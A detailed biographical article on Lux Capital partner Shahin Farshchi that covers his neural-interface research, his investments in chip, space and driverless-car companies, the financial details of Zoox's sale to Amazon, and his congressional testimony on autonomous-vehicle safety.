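# Shahin Farshchi: from electrical engineer to technology investor at Lux Capital

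## Education and early engineering work

Shahin Farshchi is an electrical engineer and a partner at Lux Capital, an American venture capital firm. He has spent most of his career funding companies that make chips, satellites, driverless cars and artificial intelligence. Before that he wrote software, worked on hybrid cars at General Motors and built small radio sensors to record signals from the brain. His title was general partner in 2023 and is partner on Lux Capital's 2026 page about him, *Shahin Farshchi, PhD*.

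A venture capital firm invests other people's money in young companies in return for shares. Its partners are the senior members who choose the investments. Young companies sell their shares in funding rounds, usually a seed round first, then a Series A, then larger rounds if they grow. The partner who leads an investment negotiates the terms of the firm's stake and usually becomes the firm's main contact with the company. Lux favours deep tech companies, whose main risk is whether anyone can make a difficult piece of science or engineering work and then sell it. Such companies tend to need more time and money than their founders expect. In a 2017 interview with HuffPost, Farshchi gave the example of battery start-ups of the previous decade, which had to set up factories and produce in volume before consumer electronics makers would take a risk on them.

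### Colleges and first jobs

Farshchi grew up in Albany, California, next to Berkeley, where his father was a graduate student. He told HuffPost that his interest in cars, computers and space came largely from the television series *Knight Rider*, which featured a talking car, and *Star Trek*. His first computer came from an aunt who owned a small computer shop. He moved to Iran in high school, kept tinkering with the same ageing computer there, and returned to the United States for college.

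Farshchi began his higher education at a California community college, which he said he attended in the late 1990s. He called himself "a product of the California community college system" when he testified at a June 2023 hearing of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, whose transcript was published as *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He recalled that the colleges taught vocational skills for existing trades and prepared students to transfer to four-year universities, and he told the committee that the system was the reason he was sitting in front of it. He did not name the college, and his professional biographies omit this stage, so the account rests on his word, though there is no obvious reason to doubt it.

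He went on to earn a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering and computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, according to the witness biography that the U.S. Congress published for the hearing. He then earned a master's degree and a doctorate in electrical engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). NFX's *Shahin Farshchi*, an entry in an online directory of investors, also lists a minor at UCLA's business school, the Anderson School of Management.

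The directory is also the best source on his early jobs because it lists employers and years, while the biographies describe the jobs only in general terms. Farshchi was a software engineer at Aurorasoft in 1999 and at Telegenisys in 2000, an engineer at General Motors in 2001 and an electronics engineer at Intelligent Control Systems in 2003. Each job began and ended within a single calendar year. The software jobs are consistent with the witness biography's mention of Silicon Valley start-ups, and he probably held them while he was still a student. The same biography credits him with research on new techniques for semiconductor manufacturing but gives no date, laboratory or result.

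Farshchi finished his bachelor's degree in the slump that followed the dot-com boom, when Silicon Valley was short of work. In Xconomy's *How Will Mobility Industry Take Shape?*, a 2018 interview, he recalled feeling a little disillusioned with the place and said he went to Detroit, "ironically, in search of greener pastures." He liked cars, and General Motors had offered him a job on hybrid electric vehicles, so in 2001 he moved to Michigan to work at the company's technical centre in Warren, outside Detroit.

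Farshchi stayed at General Motors for a year at most. He told Xconomy that he could not picture spending his working life inside a gigantic corporate machine, and that he would not do it again. He gave much the same reason in remarks published by MITRE Engenuity, a non-profit technology foundation, saying he was more of a West Coast start-up person than a big-company person. What he did at General Motors is less clear. According to his witness biography, he "developed hybrid electric vehicles" for the company, but as a new graduate who stayed so briefly, he was probably a junior engineer on a big programme. He kept some respect for the industry, and in 2018 he was still praising Detroit for its supply chain and for making vehicles safe and efficient.

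### A radio for brain signals

Back in California, Farshchi began doctoral work that led to published papers and a company. Engineering journals provide evidence of this period beyond his own account.

He researched neural interfaces, devices that pick up electrical signals from the brain or nerves and pass them to a computer. Nerve cells signal to each other with voltage pulses, called spikes, that last about a thousandth of a second. An electrode close to a cell can detect them, though they reach it at well under a thousandth of a volt. Researchers often want to record these signals for days in an animal that is moving freely, and a cable to the instruments gets in the way. A radio link removes the cable, but the animal must then carry the amplifier, the converter that turns voltages into numbers, the transmitter and the battery. All of these must be small, and the electronics must use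 little power.

In *A TinyOS-enabled MICA2-based wireless neural interface*, a 2006 article in *IEEE Transactions on Biomedical Engineering*, Farshchi and his co-authors described two ways engineers had built such interfaces. Some designed their own integrated circuits. A custom chip is tiny and uses very little power, but it costs a lot to develop, and every improvement brings more expense and another wait for manufacturing. Others assembled ordinary personal-computer parts, which performed well but made the system large and drained its power supply.

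The UCLA group wanted something in between and chose the mote, a small commercial circuit board with a processor and a radio. Manufacturers intended motes for slow measurements such as temperature, humidity and light. The group added a neural interface to a model called the MICA2, which ran TinyOS, an operating system for small wireless sensors. Part of the appeal was that programmers around the world would keep improving TinyOS, and a neural recorder built on it could use their advances in networking without a new chip.

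The electronics amplified the faint voltage from the electrode and converted it into 8-bit samples, which the mote transmitted by radio as they were taken. A receiver forwarded them to a PC over a serial cable. The link carried 9.6 kilobits per second, which the user could use for one electrode channel or divide among as many as six. The system drew less than 66 milliwatts, a rate at which a pair of AA batteries would last roughly four days.

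The weak point was the data rate of 9,600 bits per second. If every bit carried signal, at 8 bits per sample, this allowed 1,200 samples per second, or 200 for each of six channels. Because sampling can capture only frequencies below half the sampling rate, one channel could follow a signal up to 600 cycles per second, and six channels only up to 100 each. That is enough for the slow rhythms that large groups of nerve cells produce together, but too coarse for the shape of a single spike, much of which lies at higher frequencies. The group presented the work as a demonstration of both the strengths and the limitations of TinyOS sensors for long-term monitoring.

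Other UCLA researchers faced the same problem in computer science. Greenstein, Mar and colleagues, including Farshchi, wrote *Capturing High-Frequency Phenomena Using a Bandwidth-Limited Sensor Network* about motes, which cannot transmit raw neural signals or human speech in real time. A mote can instead filter the data and send only the interesting parts. But the right filter settings depended on the surroundings and on network congestion, both of which kept changing, so an engineer could not choose the settings once and leave them.

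In *Bi-Fi* (2007), Farshchi, Pesterev and colleagues raised the raw data rate to 32 kilobits per second, close to the motes' maximum. One channel sampled 4,000 times a second at 12 bits produces 48 kilobits per second, more than the radio could carry, so they compressed the signal using adaptive differential pulse-code modulation. This method transmits the difference between each sample and a prediction based on earlier ones, and adjusts its step size as the signal grows or shrinks. The differences are usually smaller than the samples, so they need fewer bits.

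To send even less data about spikes, the mote could detect a spike and transmit only that part of the signal with a time stamp, or reduce that part to two numbers, the spike's height and width. This cut network traffic and extended battery life. But different cells can produce spikes of similar height and width, so those two numbers might not tell them apart, and researchers could not recover the full waveform later.

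In a follow-up paper of April 2010, *Embedded Neural Recording With TinyOS-Based Wireless-Enabled Processor Modules*, Farshchi, Pesterev and colleagues added an amplifier chip of their own design to the commercial motes. The user could now change the amplifier's gain remotely from a computer, along with its high-pass corner, the frequency below which it suppresses the signal. Raising that corner removes the slow rhythms and leaves the spikes.

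The user could also switch the mote remotely between two modes. In real-time mode, it continuously sent 4,000 12-bit samples a second, more than three times the best single-channel rate of the 2006 system, which used 8-bit samples. In spike-only mode, it sampled one channel 16,670 times a second, fast enough to follow a spike's rise and fall, and sent only the spikes' heights and widths. Sending the raw samples would have required about 200 kilobits per second, six times what the 2007 motes could carry. A database server stored the results, and a separate program let researchers browse them.

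The project began as a way to avoid custom chips, but four years later it included a custom amplifier chip. This was still a sensible compromise, because the group designed its own chip only for the front end, where the signal is faintest and general-purpose parts perform worst, and continued to buy the processor and radio. However, the fast mode of the 2010 system handled only one channel, while the 2006 system could handle six, and neuroscientists who study how cells work together usually want many.

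The index keywords for the 2010 paper by Farshchi and colleagues suggest that it involved electrodes implanted in the mouse hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. The affiliation on the paper's record is Lux Capital Management in New York, while the 2007 paper's was UCLA. Farshchi had become an investor by the time the last of this research was published.

Lux Capital's page says that during his doctorate he was "designing chips, systems, and software to capture and interpret brain signals". The papers support this description fairly well, including the chips, the systems and the capture of signals. "Interpret" is generous, because the software found spikes, measured them and stored them for people to look at, but did not work out what the brain was doing.

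### Vista Integrated Systems

Farshchi also tried to make a business of the technology. He co-founded Vista Integrated Systems, which, according to the U.S. Congress biography, built wireless vital-sign monitors based on the neural interface from his doctorate. The 2007 paper shows how he could adapt a brain-recording system to monitor vital signs. In it, Farshchi and colleagues attached a commercial interface board to the mote, used it to transmit pulse rate and blood oxygen, and proposed the system for monitoring people as well as rodents. Once the radio, server and software existed, he could make a new product by changing the sensor. Vital-sign monitors also had far more possible customers, since hospitals check nearly every patient's pulse but rarely put electrodes in the brain.

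Nearly everything public about Vista comes from one sentence, which appears with small changes in Farshchi's congressional biography, in Xconomy and in a speaker biography from the Association for Corporate Growth (ACG). The three versions look like copies of a single text, so they are hardly independent sources. The founding date is also uncertain. Lux Capital says he started his first company in 2004, based on his doctoral research, but does not name it. The ACG biography mentions both the 2004 start-up and Vista without connecting them. They are probably the same company. If so, he founded Vista about two years before the first of the journal articles and left for Lux in 2006 or 2007.

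There is no record of how many monitors Vista made, whether anyone bought them, who funded the company or how it ended. The closest thing to an account of its fate is Farshchi's remark to MITRE Engenuity that, like many naive graduate students, he had started a company around his research, and that it was "a great science project, but not a great business". He did not name the company there either, but the description fits Vista. He said that learning to tell a science project from a business became very valuable to him as an investor.

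Seed to Scale's podcast episode *Shahin Farshchi, Partner at Lux Capital, on leading the deep tech boom*, which covers both his start-up and his investing, includes a related lesson among its topics, that people badly underestimate the time and money it takes to bring a product to market. It is not clear whether he learned this at Vista or from the companies he later funded. He does not seem to consider a short time as a founder much of a handicap. In another interview, Flyover Labs' *Shahin Farshchi, Partner at Lux Capital*, he argued that seeing many start-ups through from beginning to end may teach a person as much as running one for years, and perhaps more. Many founders would disagree with this view, which an investor would be inclined to hold.

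## Joining Lux Capital and choosing companies

When Farshchi joined Lux Capital, it was a small New York firm with little presence on the West Coast, and he had never worked in venture capital. He told Flyover Labs in 2016 that he had given up on selling his patient monitors to hospitals and had got to know a few venture capitalists. Lux then asked whether he wanted to try the job, and he "effectively became the walking Lux West Coast Office".

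Farshchi probably joined Lux Capital in 2006. The firm gives that year on its 2026 page, and also gave it in December 2011 when announcing his promotion to principal, a rank below partner. Farshchi told HuffPost in 2017 that he had joined in 2007, though in late 2016 he had described himself as ten years into the job. He may have started gradually, since the 2011 announcement also mentions a postdoctoral post at UCLA, and his 2007 research paper still listed UCLA as his affiliation.

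Farshchi was probably promoted to partner in 2014 or early 2015. Private Equity Wire's undated *Lux Capital makes investment team promotions* mentions that he had recently led Lux's founding investment in the chip company Flex Logix. That company was ten years old in November 2024, according to *Flex Logix Acquired By Analog Devices* (Ward-Foxton, 2024). Farshchi was already a partner when he presented the webinar *Hardware-focused VC suggests 5 ways to build value into your startup* in May 2015.

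Lux grew much larger while Farshchi worked there. The firm started in 2000 and finished raising its second fund, of nearly $100 million, in 2007, according to Lux Capital (2013). A fund is a pool of money that outside investors commit for the firm to invest over several years. Lux's investors include foundations, university endowments and technology billionaires, as Marinova reported in *Lux Capital Raises More Than $1 Billion Across Two New Funds* (2019).

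By April 2015 Lux Capital was managing $700 million. In August 2019 it was managing more than $2.4 billion, according to *Lux Capital Raises More Than $1 Billion* (2019), an announcement from Cooley, a law firm that advised Lux. By April 2023 the total was above $5 billion, according to Cooley's *Lux Capital Closes Lux Ventures VIII at $1.15 Billion* (2023), and Farshchi gave Congress the $5 billion figure that June.

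In January 2026 Lux announced a ninth fund of $1.5 billion, its largest so far. The firm had 44 people managing $7 billion, according to Lux Capital's *Announcing Lux Ventures IX*. Sidley (2026), the law firm on the deal, gave a total of over $7 billion. Neither source is independent of Lux. Such totals also usually include estimated values for shares in private companies, so some of the growth may be unrealized gains.

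### From introduction to investment

Farshchi described his method most fully to Flyover Labs. He finds most companies through introductions from chief executives he has already funded, their colleagues, and investors he has worked with. He has rarely written to founders cold. In one case, a friend who could not get a reply from a company gave him an email address. Farshchi sent a couple of sentences about his view of the field and eventually invested.

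Farshchi argued that Silicon Valley's network is so tight that a well-connected entrepreneur will soon reach the right investor, and that anyone starting a company should be well connected. Relying on connections is efficient for the investor, but it fits poorly with Lux's claim to find founders whom others have overlooked.

Farshchi wants founders to have a vision they can explain well enough to recruit very good people. Those people attract more good people, and the team can then do things that had seemed out of reach. He also wants a new technology that could upset an industry worth billions of dollars.

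Early on, he spent most of his effort checking whether founders could build what they promised. He found that the right team usually delivered, though sometimes late and over budget, but that customers often would not pay for the result. He decided he should have assumed the technology would work and asked whether there would then be a good business. That assumption is safer for a better radio chip, which may need only time and good engineers, than for a new battery chemistry, which may never work.

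To test the market, Farshchi talks to as many potential customers as he can. They lose nothing by calling a start-up's product interesting, so he asks what it would take for them to buy it or enter a partnership now. He adapted this question from one he learned as a student, when he spent a summer selling cars at a Nissan dealership. His employer there trained him to ask what it would take for the customer to buy that day.

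A useful answer names a performance target, a price or a production volume. Farshchi is much more interested if the company can reach that target with the current funding round, and if the customer will commit on terms that favour the company. He also wants customers big enough to bring the company many millions of dollars.

Lux sometimes invests before there is a product to test. According to dot.LA's summary of a podcast interview with Farshchi, it will write cheques of $10 million to $15 million for people it believes in, even if their company does not exist yet. In 2013, $15 million was the most that Lux's third fund would commit to a company over its whole life. Farshchi said that founders of expensive deep tech companies increasingly want a wealthy investor from the start.

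Lux has also started companies. Around 2008 Farshchi's partner Josh Wolfe, a co-founder of Lux, saw that few investors were looking at nuclear waste, so the firm created a company and hired industry veterans to run it. After the Fukushima disaster of 2011 the company won work from the plant's operator, and it later sold for almost $400 million, by Farshchi's account.

He describes his role after investing as something like that of a personal coach. He helps founders recruit, introduces them to customers and to other Lux companies, and works with them on product decisions, partnerships and the next funding round. Some of the job is listening over a beer. It can also mean putting in more money when nobody else will. Some of the companies that made the most money for Lux had great trouble raising funds at several points, he said, and their survival depended on whether existing investors would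 keep funding them.

### Expecting to be wrong

Farshchi told HuffPost that getting comfortable with being wrong had been the biggest challenge of his career. He had grown up in a culture that treats being wrong as shameful, trained as an engineer to look for the one right answer, and then spent years on a doctorate proving himself right. Most start-ups fail, so an investor who turns down every company will be right more often than one who invests, but will never fund a success.

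An investor can make money even if most of the companies it backs fail. In a hypothetical example, an investor puts $5 million into each of ten companies, $50 million in all. Nine fail and return nothing, but the investor sells its stake in the tenth for $100 million, doubling its money overall.

The successful investment had to return ten times its cost just to cover the other nine. If the stake was 20% of the company, a $100 million payout required a company worth $500 million, which helps explain why Farshchi looks for such large markets. Doubling the money over ten years is a return of only about 7% a year before the firm's fees.

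Farshchi advised himself to identify the risks but give more weight to how much a company could earn if it succeeded. Ten years into the job, he said he was still "gathering the courage" to do this. The reasoning is sound up to a point, but it can excuse almost any bad investment, because a large enough imagined payoff makes a tiny chance of success look attractive. The customer test is a useful check against this.

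He also thought that so many biofuel, battery and chip start-ups of the previous decade ran out of money because their founders expected a laboratory demonstration to bring in the next investors. Only venture capitalists would fund them until the technology worked at full scale, and reaching that scale was expensive. Biofuel companies had to show plants that could produce hundreds of thousands of tons, and battery makers needed factories.

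Chip companies had to build large software and support teams for famous customers who at first bought modest volumes at very low margins. Their early investors had to find millions of dollars a month to keep them going. Companies that harvested stray energy to make power had to redesign their product for each customer, because a steel mill, a carmaker and a furnace company each wanted their own version.

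Lux can now provide much of the later funding itself. In 2019 it raised $550 million for larger, more mature companies, mainly ones it already owned shares in. In 2021 it raised another $800 million for promising companies inside and outside its portfolio, according to Cooley's *Lux Closes Two Funds at $1.5 Billion* (2021). This makes a good company less likely to fail between developing its technology in the laboratory and manufacturing it, but it also lets Lux fund a bad company for longer.

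His more recent interviews show much the same approach. Tabibian (2025), in *Shahin Farshchi Ph.D, General Partner at Lux Capital*, summed it up as outstanding teams, market readiness, patience and letting entrepreneurs point to the next great sector. On the podcast Bankless, apparently in 2026, Farshchi said he was particularly interested in creating markets where none exist. In 2016 he had emphasized disrupting existing industries, and the change makes his customer test harder to apply.

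Farshchi told Bankless that he was not particularly excited about humanoid robots and was cautious about robots in the home. He argued that a robot built for one task will usually do it better than a general-purpose one, and that investors and founders have a financial motive to present one machine as the answer to every problem. He saw plenty of work left for robots in factories and warehouses, where the tasks are more limited and the savings are easier to calculate.

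Even there, he thought the main obstacle might be proof of value more than technology. A café owner can work out how much a $5,000 coffee grinder will earn, but a robot that only ten customers have used is much harder to justify.

Formic, one of Lux's companies, sells a robot's work as a service so that factory owners do not have to buy the machine. Farshchi said Formic had hundreds of deployments across the United States, mostly with customers who had never automated before and who came to it because they could not find workers. His firm partly owns Formic, and he gave no figures for its revenue or profit.

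### What he led and what Lux owns

Farshchi's own investments are easy to confuse with Lux's. Leading an investment for Lux also differs from leading the whole funding round, which may include several firms. The table covers his main chip, space and industrial companies.

| Company | What it makes | His documented role | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiBeam | Chips that send high-definition video by radio | Found the investment, according to Lux in 2011; led it, by his own later account | Silicon Image bought it for $25.5 million in 2011 |
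| Silicon Clocks | Tiny vibrating parts that keep time in electronics | Found the investment, according to Lux in 2011; led it, by his own later account | Silicon Labs bought it for $22 million in 2010 |
| Flex Logix | Designs for chip circuits that customers can reprogram | Led Lux's founding investment | Analog Devices bought its technology in 2024 and hired its technical team; price undisclosed |
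| Planet | Small satellites that photograph the Earth | Found and led the investment; Wolfe helped lead it | Shares trade on the New York Stock Exchange |
| Astranis | Low-cost telecommunications satellites | Led the investment | No sale or stock market listing on Lux's 2026 page |
| Relativity Space | Rockets, with a highly automated factory | Led the investment | No sale or stock market listing on Lux's 2026 page |
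| Impulse Space | Spacecraft that move satellites between orbits | Investor, according to an outside profile; no evidence that he led | No sale or stock market listing on Lux's 2026 page |
| Formic | Robots as a service for factories and warehouses | Board member, according to an outside profile | Hundreds of deployments, by his account |

The early chip deals look less successful in detail than they do in a biography. Silicon Image bought SiBeam in 2011, paying about $14.9 million in cash and the rest in shares. Lux's 2026 page names Lattice Semiconductor as the buyer, but Lattice acquired SiBeam only by buying Silicon Image in 2015, and announced in 2018 that it would close the SiBeam business. SiBeam had raised more than $112 million, over four times its sale price, so its investors as a group lost most of their money. Lux's result depends on when it invested and on what terms, which are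 not public.

Silicon Clocks was still an early-stage company when it sold, according to Silicon Labs' *Silicon Laboratories Acquires Silicon Clocks and CMEMS(TM) Technology* (2010). Even if Lux had owned all of it, the $22 million price would have been less than about a quarter of the size of Lux's 2007 fund and under 1.5% of its 2026 fund. As Lux grows, a single success has to be much bigger to matter.

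Flex Logix lasted longer and licensed its designs to more than 40 companies, as Flaherty reported in *ADI buys Flex Logix embedded FPGA assets*. But Jon Peddie Research judged in *Flex Logix took eFPGA wiring into AI inference* that its revenue did not justify the $82 million it had raised as an independent company. Without knowing the sale price, nobody outside the deal can tell whether Lux made a profit.

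Farshchi said in 2016 that he led Lux's investment in Planet, which is compatible with Wolfe's speaker biography in *Investing at the Cutting Edge* (Wolfe, 2023), which credits Wolfe with helping to lead it. The evidence that Farshchi led the investments in Astranis and Relativity Space is a podcast website's biography of him, which he or Lux probably supplied.

Bloomberg's *Lux Capital Raises $1.5 billion for Its Largest Ever Fund* (2026) reports that Lux wrote one of the first cheques to Anduril, the weapons maker. Farshchi's page on Lux's website lists Anduril among the firm's investments, but there is no sign that he led the investment. Wolfe and Brandon Reeves, another Lux partner, are credited with helping to lead it, and Lux Capital's *Lux Expands and Grows* mentions Reeves's part.

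Companies also disappear from his biographies over time. An older profile on O'Reilly's website credits Farshchi with leading investments in Scaled Inference, Plethora and Brightsky Labs, none of which appears on his 2026 Lux page. The companies may have failed, or Lux may have wanted a shorter list. Either way, the published lists favour successes, so readers can't work out from them how often he has been right.

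### Board seats

An investor who leads a funding round often gets a seat on the company's board. The board hires and dismisses the chief executive and approves major decisions such as budgets, new share sales and the sale of the company. A director has to act in the interests of the company as a whole, which can be uncomfortable when the director's own firm wants to sell its shares or avoid putting in more money. Some investors attend board meetings only as observers, without a vote.

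An undated profile on the networking site Draftboard lists Farshchi as a board member of Formic, Epsilon3, Column, and the computing companies Majestic Labs and Cognichip. The space news outlet Payload also includes Epsilon3, which makes software for running space missions, in a list of Lux's early space investments, but that doesn't confirm his board seat. Lux names no current board seats on Farshchi's page, so the Draftboard profile is the only source for all five, and they may be out of date.

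## Zoox and the move into artificial intelligence

Zoox is probably Farshchi's best-known investment, but it would have struggled to pass his customer test. When Lux invested in 2015, the company was about a year old and wanted to run a fleet of driverless taxis without steering wheels. No customer could commit to riding in a vehicle that did not exist and was not yet legal on the road in most places.

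### A car without a driver's seat

Tim Kentley-Klay, a designer from Melbourne, and Jesse Levinson, who researched driverless cars at Stanford University, founded Zoox in 2014. In November 2014, the Australian venture capital firm Blackbird sent its investors a memo, reprinted in its *Investment Notes* (2018), explaining why it was putting $500,000 into Zoox's first funding round of $1.3 million. Zoox planned a symmetrical vehicle that could drive in either direction, operated entirely by software and without manual controls. Fortune (2024) described a 2015 company sketch that also had no driver's seat and had the front seats turned round so that passengers faced each other.

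Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent, instead adds its sensors and computers to ordinary cars, in which a person can sit at the wheel and take over if the software fails. Zoox gave up that safeguard, and Aicha Evans, who joined as chief executive in 2019, told the investor Reid Hoffman that this was why the company had built its own vehicle, with duplicate sensors and systems that keep working when a part fails.

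The founders limited the problem by restricting the taxis to set city zones and having people in a control centre handle whatever the software could not. Blackbird thought this gave Zoox a better chance of launching within six years, while software that had to handle every situation alone might take decades. In the original plan, remote staff could take over the driving, but according to Evans's later account, they only give guidance and the vehicle decides whether it is safe to proceed.

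According to the memo, the driver accounted for about two-thirds of the cost of a taxi, and the price of the laser sensors that driverless cars relied on had fallen from more than $70,000 to about $7,000. Blackbird still called the valuation "astronomical", but reasoned that even if the taxi service never launched, the technology should be worth something to one of the big companies watching the field.

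Lux Capital dates its investment in Zoox to 2015. Wellfound's directory listing, *Zoox Funding Information*, places Lux in the seed and Series A rounds. Zoox raised $40 million over four seed rounds and then $250 million in its Series A, according to SmartCompany, an Australian business site. Blackbird joined three of the four seed rounds, so it and Lux were probably early investors together. Tobe (2016) reported in *Zoox raises $50 million for their stealthy Silicon Valley venture* that Composite Capital Management, a Hong Kong hedge fund, had led a $50 million instalment of the Series A by late 2016. The amount Lux invested and the price it paid are not public.

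Farshchi led Lux's investment in Zoox, according to Xconomy. There is no sign that Lux led any of the funding rounds, and by April 2020 none of Zoox's eight directors came from the firm.

In July 2018 Zoox announced a Series B of $500 million. The company was then valued at $3.2 billion and had raised about $790 million. SmartCompany reported a total of $966 million, but it seems to have added Australian dollars to American ones.

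### The sale to Amazon

Less than two years later, Zoox was running out of money. In March 2020 it needed at least $150 million to $200 million to operate through the end of the year, and potential investors were backing away as the pandemic spread. The best account of what happened next is *Wei v. Levinson* (McCormick, 2025), a Delaware Court of Chancery ruling in a lawsuit over Zoox's sale. Its facts come from the complaint and the documents the complaint relies on, and have not been tested at trial.

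Zoox's two largest preferred shareholders, Grok and Primavera, offered a $250 million loan that Zoox would have to repay two and a half times over if it found new equity funding or a buyer. They also offered to buy new shares at a valuation of just $500 million. Cruise, the driverless-car subsidiary of General Motors, bid $400 million. The chipmaker NVIDIA proposed to invest $400 million at a valuation of $2 billion, later raised to $2.4 billion, but wanted the right to license Zoox's technology to others, including Zoox's competitors, without paying royalties.

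Amazon first offered $600 million in cash for Zoox and within days agreed to pay $1.3 billion. Cruise returned with an offer of $1.05 billion, but by then Zoox had promised to negotiate only with Amazon. The sale closed in August 2020 at about 60% below Zoox's 2018 valuation.

Despite that fall, investors who bought shares in 2018 did not necessarily lose 60%, because venture capital firms usually buy preferred shares, which entitle them to a fixed sum from a sale before the holders of common shares, such as founders and employees, receive anything. If the company sells for enough, preferred shareholders can give up the fixed sum and take a proportional share of the price instead.

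The first $1.07 billion from any sale of Zoox went to lenders and preferred shareholders: $300 million to holders of notes (loans that could turn into shares), $478.5 million to Series B shareholders and $293.2 million to Series A shareholders. Series A investors would get more only if the price passed about $2 billion, and Series B investors only above about $2.9 billion. At a price of $1.3 billion, both groups could expect to get roughly their money back, although the Series B investors had paid far more per share.

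Less than $230 million remained for common shareholders, before deductions for costs and staff bonuses. Zoox estimated the payment at $0.69 to $0.76 per share, according to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Limits Discovery In Appraisal Proceeding To Materials Available*. If that was the price for common stock, as seems likely, an early investor who had paid 10 cents a share would have received about seven times its money, while one who had paid a dollar would have lost money.

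Some investors held several kinds of shares, including Threshold Ventures, which owned 7.3 million common shares, 4.4 million preferred shares and $1 million in notes. A spreadsheet from May 2020 showed Grok receiving between $230 million and $261 million on its $211 million, depending on who paid for the staff bonuses.

Lux's return is not public. Fox Business' *Amazon agrees to buy self-driving startup Zoox for over $1 billion*, citing The Information, said that most investors were getting their money back and some were making a profit. It named Lux as an investor but did not say which group Lux was in. Lux probably broke even if it held mainly Series A shares, but it could have made a good profit if it held cheap common shares from a seed round.

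Two former common shareholders sued, arguing that Zoox's leaders had put their own interests and those of preferred shareholders first. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Deal Saved Zoox Robotaxi From Liquidation, Court Told* (2024) reported that a defence lawyer told the court Zoox had been on the brink of liquidation. McCormick let the claims over the sale proceed against the directors with alleged conflicts of interest and dismissed the claim against Amazon for aiding them. The case, in which Farshchi is not a defendant, was still going in March 2026, according to *Zoox Stockholders Push For Amazon Ex-Exec's Texts, Emails* (Rutz, 2026).

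### Zoox in 2026

Zoox carried its first paying passengers in August 2026, nearly twelve years after Blackbird's memo and six years after Lux sold its stake. The paid rides began in Las Vegas, days after the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety agency, exempted Zoox from rules that require human controls. The exemption covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, according to Reuters' *Amazon’s Zoox to start paid robotaxi rides in Vegas next week* (2026). Zoox began serving the city's airport in September, according to Fox Business' *Zoox launches robotaxi service at Las Vegas airport* (2026).

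In December, Zoox expanded its robotaxi service across much of San Francisco, but only for people on a waiting list, according to *Amazon-Owned Zoox Expands Robotaxi Service Across San Francisco* (Maxwell, 2026). The company says about a million people have ridden in its vehicles. Its existing factory can reportedly build 10,000 vehicles a year, four times what the exemption allows.

In July Zoox recalled its whole fleet after one of its taxis drove into heavy smoke at the scene of a fire. The vehicle braked hard and stopped, and an employee guided it out remotely. Zoox blamed software that could fail to detect heavy smoke.

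### Aeva

Farshchi also led Lux's part in forming Aeva, which makes sensors for driverless cars. In 2018 he told Xconomy about an investment in a secretive sensor company started by former Apple engineers, which was almost certainly Aeva. Most laser sensors measure distance by timing the reflections of light pulses. Aeva's sensor sends a continuous beam whose frequency rises and falls, and compares the returning light with the outgoing light. This gives each point's distance and its speed towards or away from the sensor, because motion shifts the frequency of the reflected light. A car can then tell a moving pedestrian from a post without comparing several images.

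Aeva has been publicly traded since 2021. Farshchi joined its board when the company began in December 2016, according to The Org, an online directory of company staff. The Org's entry is undated and Lux Capital's 2026 page does not mention the board seat, so it is unclear whether he is still a director.

### How his forecasts have held up

In early 2018 Farshchi predicted that self-driving vehicles would account for about 0.01% of the miles driven in the United States within two years, a single-digit percentage between 2020 and 2030, and a double-digit percentage between 2040 and 2050. He meant the first figure to sound tiny, but it was far too high. Americans drive roughly 3.3 trillion miles a year, so 0.01% is 330 million miles. Waymo, the leader at the time, announced in January 2020 that its cars had driven 20 million miles on public roads in total.

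The industry may be reaching his 2020 figure about now. Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis in June 2026, according to Maxwell. If each drives 60,000 miles a year, a generous assumption, they cover about 234 million miles, or 0.007% of the national total. Zoox and other fleets would add a little. Reaching 1% by 2030 would take about 550,000 such vehicles, about 140 times as many as Waymo recalled. That looks very unlikely, though cars that drive themselves under human supervision would raise the share if he meant to count them.

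Farshchi expected companies running fleets to roll out self-driving technology gradually, and gave Zoox operating in selected urban areas as an example. The business largely works this way in 2026.

### A safety standard borrowed from aviation

Farshchi set out his test for driverless cars at the 2023 hearing of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. Eric Sorensen, a congressman from Illinois, had met bus workers' union leaders who were worried about driverless buses. He asked how anyone could ensure safety if such buses carried children, and how to protect the vehicles from hackers.

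Farshchi replied that aircraft had become very safe because they had to meet set guidelines before they could fly. He said driverless cars were still where aviation had been in the early 20th century, and nobody yet knew all the ways they could fail. Once engineers found the weak points, regulators could draw up tests like those for crashworthiness. He thought the cars should have to be safer than human drivers, and that the country was "still two steps away" from a framework that could check this.

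He did not answer the question about hackers, but in 2018 he had told Xconomy that fooling a driverless vehicle was equivalent to firing a weapon at an aeroplane, and that lawmakers should set clear rules.

Farshchi said the cars were "perhaps 98% safe" and needed to be 99.999% safe, but he didn't say whether he was counting miles, trips or something else. If he meant miles, 99.999% means one accident every 100,000 miles, which matches the human accident rate he used as an example a moment later. But 98% would then mean an accident every 50 miles, and no company could have tested such a car on public roads for long. He probably meant the 98% loosely.

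He also suggested that if human drivers have an accident every 100,000 miles, an audit should show that a driverless car is safe for at least that distance. A single run of that length would prove little. If a car were exactly as dangerous as a human driver and its accidents happened at random, its chance of driving m miles without one would be e^(−m/100,000), or about 37% at 100,000 miles.

To bring that chance down to 5%, the car needs to drive 100,000 × ln 20, or about 300,000 miles, without an accident. An auditor could then be 95% confident that its accident rate is lower than the human one. If the car has one accident, the distance rises to about 474,000 miles.

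A test fleet could manage that in weeks. Deaths are much harder to test for because they are rare. Evans told Hoffman that Americans drive about 100 million miles for each death, so the same calculation calls for 300 million miles without a death. Zoox's exemption allows 5,000 vehicles over two years, and all of them together would need about a year of heavy use to cover that distance. The calculation also assumes that the software and the roads stay the same, but companies keep changing their software and moving into new cities.

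The exemption Zoox won in 2026 was based on a different test. The road safety agency found the vehicle as safe as an equivalent one that meets federal standards, according to Reuters, and ordered Zoox to report crashes and inappropriate stops. Those reports could help show whether the software drives better than people do, which Farshchi wanted an audit to establish.

### From chips to AI models

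A driverless car depends on neural networks, programs that learn from examples to recognise things such as pedestrians. Farshchi was also funding companies that built chips and software for these networks. A neural network passes numbers through many layers, multiplying them at each layer by stored values called weights and adding up the results. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are useful. A large network needs an enormous number of multiplications, and moving the weights between memory and processor can take more time and energy than the arithmetic.

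Nervana, founded in 2014, designed a chip and software specifically for training neural networks, when most researchers used graphics processors. Lux Capital lists it among the companies that Farshchi co-founded or led investments in, without saying which he did. Intel bought Nervana in 2016 for more than $400 million, according to the technology site Recode, and stopped developing its chips in 2020 after buying a rival design.

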